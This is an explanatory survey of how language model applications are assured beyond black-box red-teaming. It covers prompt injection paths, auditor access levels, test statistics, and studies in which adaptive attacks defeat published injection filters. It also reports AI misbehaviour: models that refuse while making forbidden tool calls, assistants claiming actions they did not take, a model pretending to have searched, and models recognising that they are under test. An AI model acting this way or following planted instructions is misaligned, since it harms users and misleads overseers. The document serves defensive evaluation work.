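# Assurance methods for language model applications beyond black-box adversarial testing

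## The parts of a language model application and what a chat tester can see

A language model application is a product built from a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) and the software, data, tools and interface around it. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that search a company's files are examples. In *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to such systems, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) list the parts that may surround the model: a user interface, connections to other services, databases, and modules that process inputs and outputs. They argue that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in these parts as well as in the model.

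Such an assessment aims to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a system has a stated property. An assessor can check a property such as "No message from outside the company can make the assistant send out a company document", but "The assistant is safe" is too vague for any evidence to settle. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes audits in much the same way, with the auditor weighing logs, documentation and deployment records as well as test results against a specified claim, within a set scope.

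A common way to gather evidence is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail as an attacker would. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, divides it into security red-teaming, which looks for breaches of properties such as confidentiality, and content-based red-teaming, which looks for offensive, biased or otherwise unwanted output. Either kind is black-box testing when the testers can only send inputs and judge outputs. Red-teamers often have only a chat window, though some read the source code first.

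### One request, followed through the system

A company might give its staff an email assistant that retrieves mail and documents, can send mail from the user's account, and shows formatted answers in a browser. This layout is common. In the reference architecture that the US standards institute NIST (2025) published for business use, an orchestration library connects the model to documents, databases and the web, and to outside applications for tasks such as generating email.

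Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise what a supplier has written about a late delivery and email the summary to her manager. A tester who types the same request can see the full user text but not what happens to it next. Microsoft says that its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, sends the text to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the remaining steps, runs safety checks throughout and logs the exchange for audit. A tester could use the log to answer many questions, but it doesn't appear in the chat.

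The orchestrator then combines the request with a system prompt, the developers' standing instructions on what the model may and may not do. Connell points out in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* that users never see this text. A tester may get the model to output something that looks like its system prompt, but can't check it against the original.

In the next step, retrieval, the application searches the mailbox and the document store and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt. The tester may see a few citations under the answer, like those Microsoft provides in Copilot so that users can check its sources, but can't see which other passages the search returned or whose permissions it ran under. Microsoft restricts Copilot to data that the individual user can already open. The email assistant might enforce a similar restriction in the search code, where the model cannot alter it,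 or it might only have a sentence in the system prompt asking the model to be discreet. The two can look identical from one employee's chat window.

The model now receives the system prompt, the request and the retrieved mail as one long text, and returns text. The tester sees at most the part of the returned text addressed to the user. The tester cannot see the assembled prompt, any intermediate outputs or the exact model version.

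Part of the model's output may be a tool call, a structured request that names a function, such as one that sends email, and supplies its arguments. The application's code reads the request and carries it out, rejects it, or first asks the employee to confirm. The tester sees the reply "I've sent the summary to your manager" and may be able to check the Sent folder, but would need the logs to see the call's arguments, the credentials used and any failed attempts.

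A filter checks the answer before it reaches the screen. The filter may be a list of rules or a second model that classifies text. If the tester gets a refusal, it could be the model's own answer or the filter's replacement for it. If only the filter blocked the answer, an attacker who rewords the request to get past it may face no other safeguard. A filter that inspects only the finished answer also runs too late to stop an email the application has already sent.

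Finally, the browser turns the answer into a formatted page, where the tester sees headings, links and pictures. Loading a picture can make the browser contact an outside server, and the address it contacts can carry data. EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak information this way. This step is less hidden than the others because a tester can watch these connections in the browser's network panel, but someone who only reads the answers will miss them.

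### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

An outsider wrote the supplier's messages, and the model reads them together with the developers' instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or place it in content that the application retrieves (indirect injection), in which case the attacker may never have used the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

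David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which an attacker enters data that the database runs as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by passing the data to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model instead receives instructions and data together in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, or train a model to give instructions priority, and David C regards these measures as ways to make attacks harder. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed the database attack.

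The non-profit security foundation OWASP (2026) publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for language model applications. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). As the headline indicates, recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects expert concern more than recorded damage.

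Indirect injection is difficult for a chat tester to assess. Moia and colleagues observe that the user of a plain chatbot fully controls what the model receives. In the email assistant, anyone who can send the employee a message controls some of that input. A tester can imitate an outsider by emailing a test account, but must guess which messages the search will retrieve for which questions.

Security engineers call the point where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees a trust boundary. The supplier's mail crosses one when it enters the prompt. There is another between the model and the mail-sending tool, because the tool uses the employee's authority to act on text that an outsider may have influenced. A third lies where the answer enters the browser. David C stresses that current models enforce no boundary inside the prompt. Any dependable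 check therefore has to be in the ordinary code on either side of the model. A tester using the chat can find out that something crossed a boundary, but it is much harder to tell from there where the check should have been or whether one exists.

### Harmful text and harmful effects

Harmful text, such as an insult or instructions for a crime, does harm when someone reads it. A harmful effect is something the application does, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that either can occur without the other, because the surrounding code determines what the application does with the model's output. The assistant may politely and truthfully write "I've sent the summary" after also copying the message to an address planted in the supplier's mail. Or the model may request a transfer of the whole mailbox, the application may block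 it because the recipient is outside the company, and the model may announce success anyway. A tester who relies on the text will miss the breach in the first case and report a breach that didn't happen in the second.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured one half of this. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools from six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked for things each field's rules forbid. They used fixed rules in code to check each tool call, and a separate check to determine whether the model's final message was a refusal. Even with a system prompt that stressed authorisation and privacy, the models refused but also made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (about 79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with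 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals.

Some of these cases are probably less strange than they sound. The check looked only at the last message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model may have fetched the data and then declined to hand it over. The tools were also imitations that returned whatever they held, so the figures count attempts. Still, a tester who read only the final message would have logged all 219 runs as safe refusals.

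In the same experiments, much depended on parts the tester can't see. GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 73% of runs under the cautious system prompt and 16% under the one that encouraged tool use. In another arm, code around the model blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. The models still attempted such calls at about the same rate (the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points). But under the neutral system prompt, the share of runs that both made a forbidden call and put private data into the answer fell in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

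Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a refusal in plain chat predicts what a model does once it has tools. They gave five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) matched requests in chat and with tools. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The tool versions named specific tools, and this difference in wording may account for part of the gap. Command R's low figure does not show good judgement, because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones, but a test that records only refusals would miss unsafe tool calls whatever the rate.

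### What each level of access allows

An assessor's access determines how much of this they can examine. The most common vocabulary for levels of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes four. Three of them concern the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly).

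| Access | What the assessor gets | Techniques it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks carried over from another model, automated searches that need no gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | The above, plus searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | The above, plus gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal representations, study of the model's mechanisms, and fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
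| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Review of code, data and development methods, and tests that complement the developer's own |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that the first three levels are cumulative and that outside-the-box access is separate from them. Someone may have all the source code but no running system to query, or have the weights but know nothing about the application. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights.

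Papers define the categories of access differently. Casper and colleagues class custom fine-tuning as a white-box technique, *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) differs even more. Its "grey-box" investigator has the logs, system prompts, retrieval store and records of tool calls, but cannot see inside the model. In Casper and colleagues' terms, most of that is outside-the-box access. Readers of an audit report can't tell from the label "grey-box" alone what the auditor had access to, so a list of the materials the auditor received is more useful.

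Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their levels with a financial firm that deploys another company's model in an assistant for its clients. The firm has the logs and the configuration, the model's provider has the weights, and an outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. They call the firm's position the most common one in practice. The company with the email assistant is in the same position if it rents its model from a provider. The weights would not help with most of what it needs to know. It can check the code, configuration and logs to find out whether the search respects each employee's permissions, which recipients the mail tool accepts, whether the filter runs before or after a message goes out, and what the browser may load.

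Lv and colleagues assume that an auditor has the application's source code, configuration files, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guardrails, as well as a running copy in a test environment. They do not assume access to model weights. With these materials they found 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used open-source agents for software work, and triggered all of them in a running system. Anyone could read the code of these agents, but a customer who buys a closed product has to get the code, or someone's review of it, from the vendor.

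Access to the weights matters for questions about the model itself, such as how hard an attacker would have to search for wording that makes it obey a planted instruction. With the weights, a tester can compute gradients, which make that search far more efficient. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do this too. Even if the model proved very resistant, the tester still wouldn't know what the mail tool does with a request that gets through.

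## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 520 requests and it handles every one correctly. If the assistant fails each request with probability p, and the result of one request doesn't affect the chances for the next, it passes all n requests with probability (1 − p)^n. An assistant that fails on average once in a thousand requests would therefore pass all 520 with probability 0.999^520, or about 59%.

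Testers can use the same formula to find an upper bound on the failure rate p. They set the probability of a clean result to 5%, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solve for p. The solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the 95% upper bound. For 520 clean requests it is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174. At any higher rate the assistant would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the tester has good grounds for ruling such rates out. However, a rate just below the bound would still mean about 5,700 failures per million similar requests. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 520 requests are too few to tell.

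For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Papers on language models sometimes use a stricter version. The formula in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which would put the upper bound for 520 clean requests at 0.71%.

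### Common failures and rare ones

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what developers may claim after a clean result on a test of this or any other size. Kaur writes about harmful answers from models, but the same arithmetic applies to an application sending an unauthorised email.

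Kaur measures a clean result by how far it should shift someone's beliefs about whether the system fails at a worrying rate, p_u, or an acceptable rate, p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result if the rate is p_u divided by its probability if the rate is p_s. For n prompts, this is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds of the worrying rate nearly fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still think the worrying rate about 44% likely.

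The table gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence. "False certification" means that a system with the stated failure rate passes the test without a failure.

| Standard | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on the worse system halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
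| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on the stakes. A regulator who initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require the standard in the last row. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to meet every standard for a 1% failure rate but only the weakest for a 0.1% rate.

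With a budget of 100,000 trials, even a clean result cannot halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An assistant that failed at that rate and handled a million requests a day would fail about fourteen times a day. Kaur argues that developers who suspect a catastrophic harm is that rare should rely on other kinds of evidence, but does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, since nobody has measured the rates well.

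Clean results are strong evidence about common failures. With 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single observed failure does whenever the worrying failure rate is above about 0.13%. Part of the reason is that a system that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the hypothesis that the failure rate is lower. However, a single failure shows that the system can fail in this way, which no number of clean results can rule out. For example, one reproduced failure refutes the claim that no outside message can make the assistant send out a company document.

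Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than setting a bound on the rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### Why attack success rate is a poor measure of a test

Kaur extends the formula from fixed lists of prompts to any procedure for finding failures, including skilled red-teaming. The two failure rates become q₁, the chance that the procedure produces a failure in a system with unacceptable risk, and q₀, the chance that it produces one in a system with acceptable risk. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

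In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against unacceptable systems 90% of the time and against acceptable ones 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much if the worrying failure rate were 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against acceptable systems 85% of the time, five campaigns that found nothing would together lower the odds less than one did before. If it succeeded against both kinds of system 90% of the time, a clean result would be worthless. The success rate against unacceptable systems is 90% in all three cases, so a report that gives only that rate doesn't show how well the test distinguishes unacceptable systems from acceptable ones.

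A tester can record successful attacks against an acceptable system if they define success incorrectly. For example, a tester who counted every email an assistant sent as a breach would record many successes even if the assistant were safe.

To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the weakness. For the email assistant, this could be a copy with its recipient check switched off. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because testers need a system they know is acceptable.

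The sample size n should count independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting each message separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A second trial means starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

### When the assumptions fail

The 0.57% bound depends on independent trials, test requests that resemble real ones, a judge that detects every failure, and test software that works.

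Trials are often not independent because authors write many prompts from one template, and a system that handles one variant will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, which raises the bound to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly where it is large.

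Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four, about half the responses were bad. As Kaur points out, readers can use these figures to estimate the share of bad prompts but not the share of bad responses, which is what users encounter.

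The second assumption, that the test requests are realistic, matters because a clean result on one kind of request puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another. If the assistant fails only on messages in Finnish, testing more English prompts won't reveal the problem. Kaur compared the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chat queries and found that prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising because the test sets imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

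Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to close this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used its failure rate to forecast the rate after release. Their studies covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. They forecast that the model would use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one.

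Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The result for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. But the data left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to an application like the email assistant. Even a large simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time.

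Deliberate attackers strain this assumption further, because they choose requests by what works and can adapt to the defences they meet.

The third assumption is that the judge, which in large campaigns is usually another language model, is accurate. If it misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from 520 clean verdicts rises to about 1.15%. False alarms also distort results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that wrongly flags 10% of good answers and misses 30% of bad ones. Such a judge would report a 10% failure rate for a system that never fails. Testers can correct for both kinds of error by having people label a sample of answers and estimating the judge's error rates from it. But estimating how many failures the judge misses requires known failures, which a clean campaign doesn't provide.

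Automated judges that do well on ordinary answers can do badly on the output of attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels, across several models and attack methods, and finds that their accuracy often falls close to chance. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the comparison measures false alarms much better than missed failures. Missed failures matter more to anyone relying on a clean result. Code can detect some failures without a judge, such as an email sent to a forbidden address.

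Faulty test software can make all these calculations meaningless. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts had never reached the model, although the software counted each as a trial. If all 43 trials had shown no successful attack, the formula would have given an upper bound of 6.7% on the attack success rate, but the four attacks that reached the model would support only a bound of 53%. The software also exaggerated the danger by recording a successful attack whenever the model used the tool the attacker wanted, even for the user's own task. On the same runs, Shaw got a success rate of 21.7% with this rule and 1.2% with a rule that checked what the model had asked the tool to do. One model with a previously reported attack success rate of 62.8% scored 0% in the corrected benchmark,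 which with 43 attacks still leaves an upper bound of 6.7%.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model normally chooses each token at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Testers who send each prompt only once or a few times may see only refusals.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts, and models with similar scores turned out to fail at quite different rates.

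The comparison also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Counting only harmful answers, Broadwater estimated 5,361 failures per 100,000 responses for Gemma 3N and 1,262 for GPT-OSS-20B. Counting every answer that should have been a refusal raised the figures to 19,504 and 1,715. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma's figure unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Gemma's estimated failure rate was therefore 2.5 to 11 times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition. The estimates come from 9,000 answers per model but only 90 prompts, so they are much more informative about those prompts than about new ones. Broadwater treats the answers as independent and acknowledges that correlation between them would make the stated uncertainty too small.

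It is unclear how many repetitions are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the rise in observed failures comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, and suggests that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour testers could observe in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it chose tokens at random, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. Llama initially looked safer than another model, Qwen2.5-7B, but looked less safe after 1,000 attempts.

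The judge's errors may account for part of that rise. Even a judge that rarely mislabels safe answers as harmful will mislabel some out of 10,000, and the human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rejected many of the same judge's "harmful" verdicts.

Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a method based on importance sampling that needs fewer. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate for that request.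 With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

They then used it to test how much wording matters, by having another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. So even a very precise estimate for one wording can be far off for the same request in other words.

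The method needs the model's weights, which a company renting its model doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also tested it only with single questions, on models that do not reason at length before answering.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without guarantees. Their method searches through the answers a model could give to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If the judge is right about each answer, the total is a proven lower bound on the true probability of harm. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero when no harmful answer turns up. A low bound doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful answers.

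### Forecasting failures that testing has not yet shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They start from the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless. A few queries usually account for much of the risk, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones. A test of 1,000 queries gives some idea of how risky the riskiest query in 1,000 is, and they try to extrapolate from this to the riskiest in 100,000.

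Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to rarer queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

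The main misuse experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. In one comparison, from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

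The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method, on average, treats the highest scores as slightly more common than they are, especially the very highest, which tilts the line towards predicting too much risk. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this the favourable direction for safety. In the later version, they caution that the size of the overestimate varies, so developers can't rely on it as a safety margin.

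The forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts did not predict how the model would respond to the attacks. They also used real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Here too, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried.

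Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, the password game and a simple navigation task, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14, and the worst failures also became less severe. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests used only kinds of input that had appeared in training. The method offers no evidence about an attack that nobody thought to include. Jones and colleagues likewise did not study attackers who adapt or deployments where the mix of queries differs from the test.

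## Adaptive attackers and faults that chat testing misses

An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence in use. A tester who runs more prompts from a fixed list learns very little about what such an attacker would find.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *AutoDojo* that, years ago, many defences for image recognition systems withstood fixed attacks with doctored images but failed once someone adapted the attack. A later study broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks of their own.

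### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defences for language models. They examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, and the others against prompt injection. Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter out text that looks like an attack, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

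The attacks came from four families: gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internals; reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success; search-based attacks, in which a language model keeps revising a pool of earlier attempts; and human red-teaming. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

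The table shows some of the results for prompt injection, all from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Code checks whether the attacker's action took place. The fixed attack is a standard message supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the search-based one.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive |
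|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from retrieved text | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | Detection filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detection filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | Detection filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
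| PIGuard | Detection filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A tester who installed PromptGuard and ran only the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score and might well have credited the filter. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini did no better with PromptGuard than without it. The headline result also needs qualifying, because none of the attack success rates for GPT-5 Mini reaches 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would raise them, but they did not test this.

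The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, but where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large advantages, including ample computing power and, for the filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break. An attacker with no such score and only a few tries would do worse. But a company has little control over how much effort a stranger puts in, and it can't count on its filter's design staying secret.

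Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants saw the agent's tool calls as it worked, but the organisers didn't tell them which defences were present, if any. Together they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison with the search-based attack, which succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search got a single run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

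Most submissions in the contest failed. In one challenge, only about 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching succeeded. If submissions were independent, a random sample of 520 would contain no success about 35% of the time. A tester with that sample could truthfully report no successful attacks on a system that contestants had already broken. The low success rate matters little here, because a contestant who finds a working message can reuse it.

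### How large the gap is

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They recorded the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. Averaged over the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

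These averages probably overstate the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but could run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked largely because the undefended model had already failed on them. The ranking of the defences also changed. Against fixed attacks, PIGuard's worst result was an attack success rate of 5.7%, compared with 25.5% for prompt sandwiching. Against adaptive attacks, its worst result was 50%, compared with 27.5% for prompt sandwiching. The choice of cases can't easily account for this reversal, because both defences faced the same ones, although with only 40 cases the difference is 20 successful attacks against 11. A company that chose between the two using the fixed results might have picked the weaker one.

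Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. When He and colleagues added attacks found by an automated attacker to Qwen3-4B's training data, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had kept producing variants of two templates, and the model had learned to resist those. The researchers then built a defence that rewards the attacker for variety and trains the model to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. That is a good result, but the defence's own designers ran the tests, as did the designers of the thirteen image defences.

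AutoDojo is meant to make adaptive testing cheap enough for routine use. Ma and colleagues object that the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study are hard to reproduce because people often helped produce them. In AutoDojo, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, analyses why they did well or badly, and writes a new one. The only feedback it receives is how many of the user's tasks the new attack hijacked. It has no access to the agent's weights or to information about which defence is running. The process stops after six rounds for each target.

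Even this modest attacker got past detection filters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% with the fixed attack to 28.0%. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter. With the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also removed so much harmless text that the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer of their ordinary tasks. Defences that restrict what the agent may do generally resisted AutoDojo better than the filters did.

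Attack success depended heavily on how the user worded the request. When the user specified every detail of the action, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to complete an online to-do list, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. Ma and colleagues explain that in the second case the attacker's text no longer has to look like an instruction, so a filter trained to spot instructions has little to detect. Testing the email assistant only with specific requests would therefore miss much of the risk from open-ended ones such as "deal with whatever the supplier needs".

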